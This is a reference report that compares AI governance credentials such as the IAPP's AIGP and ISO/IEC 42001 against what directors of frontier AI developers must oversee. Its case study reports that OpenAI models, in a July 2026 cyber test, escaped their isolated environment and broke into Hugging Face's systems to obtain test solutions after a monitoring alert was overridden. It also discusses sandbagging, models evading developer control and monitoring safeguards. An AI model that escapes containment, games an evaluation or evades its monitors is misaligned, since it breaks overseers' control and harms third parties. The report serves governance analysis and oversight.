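# AI governance certifications and AI courses for company directors: what they test and whether they cover catastrophic risk

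## What a credential proves, and what directors of frontier AI companies must oversee

AI governance credentials are certificates and professional titles for people who oversee how an organisation builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI). Associations of privacy officers, auditors, risk managers and company directors sell them, usually after a course, an exam or both. A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some people now propose requiring the directors of those companies to prove their competence in AI. If a legislature agreed, is there a certificate that the law could name?

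People use the word "certificate" for at least four different things, so answering that question requires being clear about which one we mean. It also requires a fairly exact idea of what these directors have to oversee.

### Four things that people call a certificate

A certifying body certifies a person after an independent assessment of their competence, usually an exam and often a work experience requirement as well. Holders must renew the certification every few years, and the certifier can withdraw it for misconduct or failure to stay current. The credential shows that the holder knew, or could do, what the exam covered on the day they took it, and that the certifier has not since found cause to withdraw it.

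Companies can hold certificates too. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. Auditors examine the system, and the company receives the certificate. The certificate is mostly evidence of the compliance department's work and doesn't demonstrate any director's own knowledge or skill, even if a director lists it on a CV.

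A certificate programme is a course that ends in a certificate, with or without an exam. It records what someone learned at one time. The holder usually has nothing to renew, and the provider has no further control over the holder's conduct. A certificate of completion is weaker still, because it records only that someone attended and did the coursework. It has no pass mark, so participants receive the same certificate however much they understood.

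If a statute required directors to be "certified in AI governance" without defining the phrase, companies could offer any of the four.

### What accreditation checks

Legislators could narrow the range of credentials by requiring that they be accredited. Accreditation is an outside body's confirmation that a certifier or course provider follows a recognised standard. The standard for certifying people is ISO/IEC 17024, and in the United States the ANSI National Accreditation Board assesses certifiers against it.

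The assessors examine the certifier's processes. They expect it to have based its exam on a practice analysis, a study of what people in the job do. They check how it set the pass mark, how it keeps the questions from leaking, and whether it keeps teaching separate enough from examining, since an organisation that sells both the course and the exam has a reason to pass its own customers. The certifier also needs an appeals procedure and rules for renewing, suspending and withdrawing the designation.

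Certificate programmes have their own American standard, ANSI/ASTM E2659. It requires providers to state what participants should learn, build the course around those outcomes, test whether each participant reached them and review whether the course works. The standard does not cover certificates awarded only for attendance.

Neither standard lists the subjects an AI credential must cover. An accreditor can fault a certifier for failing to study the job its exam is meant for. But if that job is privacy officer and the exam fits the work, the accreditor has no grounds to object that it lacks questions on biological weapons. A law that required "an accredited AI certification" would therefore ensure that the exam was well run but let the certifier choose what it covered.

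### Oversight and management

A director is a member of a company's board. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the company's strategy and largest commitments, and holds management to account. Outside directors typically do this part-time and have no other job in the firm. They work by reading reports, asking questions and occasionally overruling management, not by running tests or supervising engineers.

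OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how one company divides authority between management and the board. This written safety policy sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model has them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all the final decisions, including whether to release a model and how much leftover risk to accept, and can make them without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee sees how the process works and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

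OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair. The board committee's members are therefore the first people from outside management in this chain to review the decision, and effective oversight depends heavily on whether they understand it.

OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, which announced that the committee would become independent, named four members. Zico Kolter, the chair, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. That is a sensible spread for a board, but a competence rule would then apply to people who earned their seats through distinction in other fields. Whoever writes the rule would have to decide how much a general or a lawyer needs to know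 about a model evaluation. Such a director should be able to notice when management concludes more than the evaluation supports, but doesn't need to be able to run one.

### Which companies, and which risks

California has put both into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

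The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a broad, adaptable AI model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have heavier duties and must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

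Catastrophic risk has a tighter meaning in the statute than in conversation. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. Brookings shortens the first threshold to fifty deaths, but serious injuries count as well, and the California Assembly's committee analysis of the bill has the fuller wording. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

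- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

AGORA's text also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. Because the loss must come from a "single incident", unfair lending decisions spread over a million customers could cost far more than a billion dollars without counting as a catastrophic risk.

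The European Union has a similar list. Its AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in that class if its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way for providers to comply, but Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models. The experts who chaired its drafting had only about 5 to 15 providers in mind, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

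Companies that sign the chapter commit to assessing four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, addresses the same four risks and explains how the company's practices align with the Californian and European rules.

A director cannot assume that these lists match. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and says its other safety work deals with lesser harms. An incident that killed sixty people could therefore meet California's threshold for a catastrophe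 but fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Someone on the board ought to know which definition management is using when it reports that a risk is low.

### A yardstick for the credentials

Comparing a privacy association's exam with a seminar for directors requires a fixed list of subjects. This reference uses its own list and scale, given below, which do not have the authority of any regulator or certifier. They draw on SB 53, the EU Code and OpenAI's framework because a director of a frontier developer will work with documents like these.

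1. The catastrophic harms themselves. A director should know the four European risks and California's three kinds of conduct well enough to recognise one in a management report, and should know that harm can arise before any customer touches the model. Under SB 53, large developers must assess the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they have notified the office of another reasonable schedule.

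2. Dangerous-capability tests and thresholds. OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no human help. The EU Code also calls for measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, so that the company always has a next line to watch.

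3. Decisions to train, pause, use internally or release. Boards are used to product risk that begins at launch. With frontier models the decision comes earlier. At the High threshold OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release, and security controls while it develops the model. At Critical it needs safeguards during development as well, and must halt further development until it has specified what would be good enough. A company that signs the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code may go on developing, selling or using a model only after it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

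4. The limits of safety evidence. If testers fail to draw a dangerous ability out of a model, the ability may be absent, or the testers may have used poor prompts and poor tools. OpenAI for this reason treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also lists sandbagging as a research concern, meaning that a model behaves differently under test from how it behaves in real conditions. The EU Code's answer is a safety margin, which has to allow for weak testing, for later gains in capability and for safeguards that somebody manages to get around.

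5. The board's powers to stop work, commission outside tests and report. The power to stop is clear enough at OpenAI, whose board can reverse management. Outside testing is looser: the framework commits the company to it where OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and where such testing is available and feasible. Reporting runs to a clock. Under SB 53 a frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer also may not mislead the public about its compliance with its own framework, although the law spares reasonable statements made in good faith. These duties bind the company; SB 53 does not give them to directors by name.

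Each credential gets a coverage level from 0 to 3 for each subject. The examples in the table are invented. They all concern the decision to pause training, so only the depth of coverage changes from row to row.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | The syllabus covers privacy law, bias and contracts with suppliers. |
| 1 | Could fit under a general heading | The syllabus has a heading "responding to AI risk", under which a teacher might discuss a pause in training. |
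| 2 | Named in the syllabus | A module lists the conditions under which a developer should halt training. |
| 3 | A scored task requires a decision | The candidate reads test results and an incident report, decides whether training should resume, and an examiner marks the decision and the reasons. |

A multiple-choice question on the definition of a Critical threshold qualifies a credential only for level 2, however hard the question is. Remembering the definition is useful, but a director who can recite it may still approve a restart on bad evidence. Even level 3 shows only how someone decided in a written exercise, without pressure from investors.

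Each of the five subjects has its own score, because an average would let a high score on harms hide a zero on the board's powers. The scores are based on published syllabuses and exam documents, so a course gets no credit for anything a teacher adds beyond the syllabus. A credential can score low and still serve its own purpose well. For example, an excellent exam for privacy officers might score 0 on all five subjects.

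### A test case: restarting a training run after an incident

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back after a serious incident. The decision involves all five subjects, and much of the evidence about it is public.

The incident took place in July, during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability. According to the company's own account (OpenAI, 2026), the models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solutions to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review that followed, and OpenAI said it was regularly briefing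 the committee on the new controls and their effects.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. These were the incident and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in it, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence on the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

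OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later, on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its 1 September post *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level.

OpenAI wrote "we restarted" without saying who made the decision. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a designee, and the board could have reversed it. OpenAI did not say in its posts whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the restart beforehand.

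- What caused the incident, and which of the new measures deals with that cause? According to a news report, CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) had failed as much as security had, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach. Better isolation deals with the security half. To complicate matters, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. A director would want to know what management had built them to prevent.

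- Why did an earlier warning not stop the test? A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff judged that the evaluation could carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under the arrangements that OpenAI described in August, the teams who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can conclusively rule it a false alarm within 30 minutes. Has anyone rehearsed that at three in the morning, and who is entitled to overrule the person who pulls the plug?

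- Which rules governed the restart? The 2025 framework requires a halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was in progress. The director should ask to see the standard for Critical as it stood on 28 August, four days before Astra's designation, and the name of whoever approved it. If management materially changed the framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

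- What did the smaller runs show, and did anyone write down beforehand what result would have kept the large run on hold? Without such a criterion, almost any result can come to look like enough.

- How far does the evidence about Astra carry? In a simulated test that drew on the July incident, OpenAI found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of trials when it ran without production safeguards. Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it comes from the company's own test of a model that already exists. The larger runs that the company had held back, while it set higher bars for the safety and security of their training environment, were for future versions of Astra, and nobody can test those until training has produced them.

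- Who outside the company has checked any of this? The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, two days before the restart. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. That window leaves out the June warning and the safeguards that came afterwards. The committee could have asked for a second commission to cover them.

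- What do the safeguards cost, and who can switch them off? OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute that it monitors (inference being the running of a model, as distinct from the updating of it). When a run falls behind schedule, that is a tempting fifth to reclaim. There is an oddity here as well: on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs although the large one had resumed. There may be a dull explanation, such as a queue for the newly secured computers, but a director should hear it.

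- Which authorities must the company inform? SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls, provided that this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether an escape from a cybersecurity test fits those words is a question for counsel, and the 15 days run from discovery.

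- What would make management stop again? Companies that follow the EU Code must report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for proceeding would no longer hold. That duty concerns the report on a model before it goes on the market. Nothing prevents a board from demanding the same list for a training run.

A competent director could have voted either way on restarting. OpenAI had spent weeks rebuilding its test environments, had extended its monitoring and had an encouraging result from Astra. The reasons for caution were an outside review of one week in July and safety rules that the company had been rewriting ten days earlier. An examiner who set this case could mark candidates only on which gaps in the file they noticed and what they asked for before they voted, not on whether they chose to restart.

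## The IAPP's AI Governance Professional certificate

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) sells the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. It is a certification of a person, though loosely called a certificate, and must be renewed every two years. The IAPP publishes the number of exam questions on each part of the syllabus, so one can estimate how much of the exam touches on catastrophic risk.

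### A privacy association takes on AI

The IAPP is a not-for-profit association founded in 2000. According to its *About* page, it has more than 90,000 members and has awarded 100,000 certifications in total. Its other three certifications are all in privacy, covering data protection law, running a privacy programme, and privacy in technology.

The IAPP became involved in AI through its members' jobs. Brenda Leong, who was executive editor of the AIGP's curriculum, told the IAPP's own news service in 2023 that employers were asking privacy professionals to take the lead on AI. She thought the risks of AI models had enough in common with data protection to make privacy "a really sufficient place to start". That view is reasonable for a bank's credit-scoring model, and it explains much of the syllabus.

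The IAPP released the first syllabus, which it calls a Body of Knowledge, in June 2023 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Governance Professional*, 2023). The exam went on sale on 2 April 2024. In the announcement, IAPP president J. Trevor Hughes described an urgent need to "scale and professionalize the workforce" that applies AI governance (IAPP, 2024). The IAPP aims the exam at employees: people in AI compliance, risk management and legal departments, data scientists, AI project managers, the teams that keep models running, social scientists and "trust professionals". It does not list company directors, but they can take the exam.

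More recently, the IAPP itself has begun to separate the two kinds of work. Ashley Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published on 30 September 2026, has one part for the leaders responsible for oversight and accountability and another for the professional roles that support them.

The number of people who hold the AIGP is uncertain. The IAPP's total of 100,000 covers all its credentials, with no separate figure for this one. Further (2026), a data and AI company, put the number at around 2,000 worldwide in a January 2026 press release but gave no source. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor's website, puts it at about 4,000. That figure may be a misreading of the IAPP's March 2024 announcement that over 4,000 people had signed up for the training, which came before anyone had taken the exam. Further also doesn't clearly separate training from certification. In its release, the company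 counts more than 15 employees who completed the training and then introduces a list of "AIGP-certified professionals" without stating how many of them passed the exam.

### Sitting the exam and keeping the title

The IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook 2023* (2024) states that there are no prerequisites, although it also describes the exam as a test of professional competence "and experience". Someone who has never worked on an AI system, or in a company at all, can sit the exam and qualify, so the title is not evidence of experience.

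Preparation is light by the standards of professional exams. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study, less than a working week, though it says some candidates will need more and others less. The IAPP's *AIGP Exam* page lists the exam at $649 for members and $799 for everyone else. A non-member who also bought the IAPP's official textbook, *AI Governance* ($95), and its *AIGP Practice Exam Digital* ($60) would spend $954 before paying for any course. The IAPP also sells courses, but it used different groups of experts to write the training and the exam, a kind of separation that accreditors look for.

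Candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions, with no essays, at a test centre or at home under remote supervision. The advertised three hours include an optional 15-minute break, which leaves 99 seconds per question. About 30% of the questions in the 2024 format were tied to case studies.

Only 85 of the 100 questions are scored. Exam publishers commonly use unscored questions to try out new material, and that is probably why the other 15 are included, though the IAPP does not state their purpose in its handbook.

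The pass mark is 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. An exam development board uses statistical analysis to help decide how many of the 85 scored questions a candidate must get right, and the IAPP sets that number to equal 300. The IAPP does not publish the number in its handbook, so an outsider cannot tell what share of the questions a certificate holder got right. Results are broken down by part of the syllabus, but the pass depends only on the total, so a privacy lawyer who does very well on law can make up for a poor score on testing models.

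To keep the title, a holder must earn 20 continuing-education credits in each two-year term and pay a maintenance fee, which is $250 for non-members and included in membership for members. (The study guide calls the 20 credits "annual", but the handbook and the exam's sales page tie them to the two-year term.) The credits are not hard to earn. Twelve hours of AI podcasts or web conferences earn 12, reading 200 pages of AI publications earns five, and drafting an AI policy at work could earn the remaining three. Holders report activities outside the IAPP themselves, subject to random audits, and never have to take another exam if they keep meeting these requirements. Some work that earns credit is much closer to a frontier developer's problems, including red-teaming exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, but work tasks of every kind are capped at seven credits a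 term.

A holder who misses the credits or the fee is suspended and eventually loses the title. The AIGP handbook's three grounds for revocation are unpaid maintenance fees, unpaid membership fees and missing credits. The AIGP handbook refers candidates to a general IAPP handbook for exam security and appeals, but has no procedure for revoking the title of someone who does the job badly.

The AIGP also lacks accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, which a cautious legislature might ask for. The IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* page lists four of its privacy credentials as accredited under that standard, but not the AIGP. In September 2026, the AIGP was still missing from the list on the IAPP's *Certification* page. The exam may be well made, but nobody can cite this accreditation as evidence of that.

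### The four domains

Version 2.1 of the Body of Knowledge has been in force since 2 February 2026. It has four domains, and the exam blueprint sets a minimum and maximum number of questions for each.

| Domain | Questions | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | What AI is, why it needs governing, roles, policies |
| II. Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | Privacy law, other existing laws, AI-specific laws, industry standards |
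| III. Governing AI development | 21–25 | Design, training data, testing, release, maintenance |
| IV. Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | Choosing a system, assessing it, monitoring it, switching it off |

The ranges add up to between 77 and 93 questions. The midpoint, 85, is the number of scored questions, so the blueprint almost certainly leaves out the 15 unscored ones.

Each domain contains competencies, and each competency contains performance indicators, which are the specific tasks and abilities that the questions test. The indicators below use the wording of the IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025). The 2026 revision changed little outside the part on AI-specific laws.

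Domain I is an introduction for people who have to set up a governance programme. Candidates learn what makes AI different from other software (opacity, speed, scale and probabilistic outputs) and the usual principles of responsible AI, such as fairness and accountability. They also learn how to assign roles, train staff and write policies for buying AI.

Domain II shows the IAPP's origins in privacy most clearly. It starts with consent, data minimisation and sensitive data, then moves to intellectual property, discrimination, consumer protection and product liability. It then covers laws written for AI, the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

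Domain III looks the most promising for a frontier developer because it covers building models. Candidates should be able to review an impact assessment, establish that the company may lawfully use its training data, plan tests, prepare a model for release and handle incidents afterwards. But first they have to define the model's "business context and use case". That makes sense for a hospital building a tool to read X-rays, but a frontier model has no single use case, and nobody at the company intended some of its worst possible uses.

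Domain IV mainly concerns organisations that use AI. It covers comparing cloud and local deployment, reviewing the supplier's contract, monitoring the system's performance, and planning for secondary uses and downstream harms. One indicator concerns companies that deploy their own model and so take on more obligations and potentially more liability.

### What the questions ask for

The IAPP publishes three sample questions. The first is about when an AI system is explainable, and the right answer is when people can understand its input, output and functioning. The second is about the purpose of an AI impact assessment. The right answer is to understand the system's potential benefits and harms, and one of the wrong answers is about return on investment.

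The third sample question is a little harder. Candidates choose three out of five things to track once a model is in use, and get no credit if only two of their choices are correct. The sensible choices are data drift (a shift in the model's input data away from the data it was trained on), data quality and latency (the delay before the model responds). The question is a sign that the format has changed since 2024, when every question had a single correct answer.

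Three questions are a small sample, and the IAPP may have picked easy ones to avoid discouraging customers. Its own account of the exam's difficulty is better evidence. In the 2025 Body of Knowledge, the IAPP says exam questions "mostly focus" on the lower four of the six levels in Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental skills that teachers use to set learning goals. Those four are remembering, understanding, applying and analysing. The two highest levels are evaluating and creating something new.

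At the fifth rung, evaluating, a person has to "justify a stand or decision", which is close to what level 3 of the yardstick requires and to what a director does. A multiple-choice case study can test part of this, because a candidate may have to pick the best of four courses of action. But the examiner never sees the candidate's reasons, and the candidate never has to notice that an option is missing. In the restart case, half the difficulty for a director was seeing what management had left out of the file.

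The IAPP tells candidates that the verb at the start of a syllabus indicator signals how complex the questions will be. Several indicators start with "create and implement", including one about a policy for deactivating an AI system. A multiple-choice exam can show that a candidate recognises a good policy, but not that they can create one.

### Where catastrophic risk could come in

Two indicators come nearest to the subjects that a frontier director has to master.

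Under competency I.A, which covers what AI is and why it needs governing, candidates identify the types of risk that AI poses to individuals, groups, organisations and society. The syllabus lists "misalignment with objectives" as an example, alongside bias and complexity. Misalignment is the source of loss-of-control risk, in which a model pursues something other than what its developer wanted and resists correction. But the phrase also covers much less serious cases, such as a recommendation system that maximises clicks when the company wanted satisfied customers. An exam question about that system would fully satisfy the indicator.

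The other is in competency II.C, on AI-specific laws, which covers the distinct legal requirements for general-purpose models. In European law, these include extra duties for models with systemic risk. They also include documentation and copyright duties for ordinary general-purpose models, and an exam question could just as easily be about those.

The 2025 blueprint gives a range of questions for each competency, which allows a rough estimate if the exam writers spread questions evenly across indicators. Competency I.A has four indicators and gets four to six questions, so the indicator that includes misalignment gets between 1 and 1.5. II.C has five indicators and gets five to seven questions, so the one on general-purpose models gets between 1 and 1.4. Together, the two indicators get two or three of the 85 questions, or about 3% of the score. This estimate is generous because it counts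 the whole of the first indicator as misalignment, which is only one example in it.

If the exam writers devoted both competencies entirely to these matters, they would set at most 13 questions (6 + 7) on them, about 15% of the score. This is unlikely, because they would have to stop asking for the definition of AI and the risk categories of the EU AI Act. Under the even split, a candidate could get all the relevant questions wrong and still have at least 82 points available.

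A few other indicators sound more relevant to frontier developers than they are. Red teaming appears twice, once for developers and once for users of AI, as an example of a periodic check on performance, reliability and safety. Another indicator covers problems that arise "during training and testing", which, read literally, would include OpenAI's July incident. The deactivation policy covers switching a system off or restricting it to certain places, and the example reasons are regulatory requirements and performance issues.

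None of these entries specifies a kind of harm, so red teaming could mean testing whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent or whether an airline's chatbot can be manipulated into giving a refund. The indicator on deactivation also belongs to Domain IV, which covers systems already in use, but a frontier developer's board may have to stop a model before it has any customers. Assuming the same even split, these four indicators would get another five or six questions. Counting them all would raise the estimate to between seven and nine, but that would mean treating every question about testing or shutdown as a question about catastrophe.

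Against the yardstick, the AIGP comes out at level 1 on all five subjects.

| Subject | Level | Nearest entry in the syllabus |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophic harms themselves | 1 | Risks to society, including "misalignment with objectives" |
| Dangerous-capability tests and thresholds | 1 | Duties for general-purpose models; red teaming |
| Decisions to train, pause, use internally or release | 1 | Readiness for release; deactivation |
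| The limits of safety evidence | 1 | Insufficient testing as a cause of incidents |
| The board's powers to stop work, commission outside tests and report | 1 | Roles and responsibilities; incident management |

A more lenient marker might give the third subject a 2, because release is a named topic. But the examples under it are writing a model card, which is a public summary of a model and its limits, and meeting conformity requirements. A candidate can master both without learning that a test result might oblige a company to stop training. The fourth subject also comes close to a higher score. Candidates learn that too little testing leads to incidents, but they don't have to learn that even extensive testing can miss an ability the model has.

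The course would still teach a director to ask some of the right questions about the restart, such as who owns a risk, whether anybody documented an incident and what the company must disclose. But it would give them no grounds for judging the answers about model behaviour.

### What the revisions took out and put in

The certificate's 2023 syllabus had six main parts. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher on the IAPP's advisory board, said at its release that it covered "evolving safety research". By April 2024 the syllabus had seven domains. The IAPP cut them to four from February 2025 and explained the changes in its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*.

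The IAPP made much of the cut by merging overlapping indicators. It also removed four things: the history of AI, content it considered too technical and unconnected to governance, laws and frameworks not yet adopted, and the whole of Domain VII, "Contemplating ongoing issues and concerns". The title alone does not prove that Domain VII covered catastrophic risk, though the subject would fit there. But the IAPP did remove the part of the syllabus set aside for unsettled questions. Its *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* page still promised "knowledge of debated issues" as a reason to take the certification, even though the page already carried a notice about the February 2026 exam.

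The IAPP's 2025 revision added material as well as removing it. One new indicator covers NIST's ARIA programme, which develops methods and measurements for AI safety, and another covers how AI developers, deployers and users differ. The IAPP said it wanted to focus on the "practical responsibilities, not theoretical questions" that governance professionals face every day. A model escaping its test environment is still a theoretical question for most of them, though it became a practical one for OpenAI's board in July 2026.

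The changes for 2026 were smaller. The IAPP expanded Competency II.C, which had covered only the EU AI Act, to include other AI legislation that had since passed. The competency could now cover SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, although the IAPP names no statute in its summary of the changes. The IAPP also added the word "system" alongside "model" where appropriate, and added examples to some indicators.

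Agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out long tasks with tools and little supervision, does not appear in that summary. It could have entered the syllabus only as one of the new examples or under the broader word "system", not as a competency of its own. The gap is more serious for a frontier developer than for most companies, because agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

The IAPP presents the AIGP as core knowledge, promising "a fundamental understanding of AI governance" in its study guide, and does not claim to cover every niche. It left the AI laws of individual US states out of the 2025 syllabus, arguing that they could easily overwhelm the rest of the exam and that people whose organisations came under such a law would study it themselves. The same argument applies to catastrophic risk. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on a handful of companies, so ten questions on when to halt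 a training run would be useful to few of the IAPP's 90,000 members.

That seems a fair defence of the syllabus. It is harder to reconcile with the IAPP's advertising of the credential as demonstrating that a person "can ensure safety and trust" in the development of AI. A multiple-choice exam with no experience requirement could not show that for any company. A nominating committee at a frontier developer that believed this claim might seat a director who had never had to think about a biological weapon or a model that evades its monitors.

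## ISO/IEC 42001 and the training of its auditors

AIGP candidates study ISO/IEC 42001 as one item in a list of frameworks, but companies and auditors can also earn certificates specific to the standard. Companies pay auditors to check their AI management systems against it, and training firms sell courses and exams to people who want to become those auditors. A director of a frontier developer might cite either certificate as a sign that somebody competent is watching the risks.

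### What the standard requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), in December 2023. It has since become a European standard, and Slovenia's edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), came out in May 2026. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services relying on AI, so a frontier developer and a dental practice that uses a booking chatbot could seek certification against the same text.

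The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clause 4, context: the company works out what affects its use of AI, what its role is (developer, provider or customer, for example) and where the management system begins and ends.
- Clause 5, leadership: top management commits to the system, adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
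- Clause 6, planning: the company plans how to assess AI risks, how to treat them and how to assess the impact of its AI systems on other people.
- Clause 7, support: it provides money, competent staff, communication and documents.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the assessments that it planned under clause 6.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors the system, audits itself and has management review the results.
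- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures to meet the requirements, which auditors call nonconformities, and deals with their causes.

ISO uses the same outline for its management-system standards on subjects such as quality, security and AI. So a company that already has a security certificate can add one for AI fairly easily, and a security auditor can retrain to audit AI management systems.

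Clause 6 deals most directly with harm. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, a company must assess how likely each AI risk is and how serious it would be for the company, for individuals and for society. It then compares the results with its risk criteria, which set how much risk it will tolerate, and decides how to treat the risks that exceed them. The separate impact assessment covers only effects on individuals, groups and societies, not on the company.

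Annex A lists controls that a company can use to treat its risks. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy or a device. The final draft of September 2023 gives guidance on 38 controls in nine groups. Nine controls concern the life cycle of an AI system, including testing, deployment, monitoring and event logs. Five concern data, and another five concern resources. The rest cover policies, internal organisation, impact assessment, information for outsiders, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers.

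Several of these would be useful at a frontier developer, including a way of reporting concerns, the communication of incidents and an assessment of societal impacts. But none of the 38 headings mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company could fit those dangers under broad entries in Annex C, such as "safety" and "level of automation", but the annex is optional guidance, which suggests 11 objectives and seven sources of risk. The only global hazard that clause 4 requires companies to consider by name is climate change.

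### Each company sets its own limits

Under clause 4.3, the company sets the boundaries of its own AI management system. It must consider its legal and commercial circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, and it must document the scope. It could still certify one product and leave out the laboratory that trains the models.

A narrow scope also changes who counts as top management. ISO/IEC define the term as the people who direct an organisation at the highest level, but if the management system covers only part of the organisation, it means the people who run that part. At a company that certified only its office assistant, the leadership duties could fall to the head of that product, and the auditors might have no reason to speak to the parent company's board. The standard defines a "governing body", which can be a board of directors, but no heading in clauses 4 to 10 is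 about one. In NIST's AI risk framework, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. A comparison of the two documents that NIST publishes lists the standard's clauses on leadership, AI policy and management review as the nearest matches.

The company also chooses its controls. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and explains what it included and excluded. It may leave out items from Annex A or add its own. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, which advertises Google's certificate, says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The company sets its own risk criteria too, which Speeki, a compliance vendor, describes as the organisation's appetite and tolerance for harms from AI.

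Suppose two developers have models that are equally good at finding flaws in other people's software. One has a rule that training must stop at that level until better safeguards are ready. The other accepts the risk as long as a senior manager signs a form each month. If both have assessed the effects on society, recorded their reasons and followed their rules, an auditor could find that both conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor would record a nonconformity against a third developer that had an even stricter rule but forgot to apply it one month.

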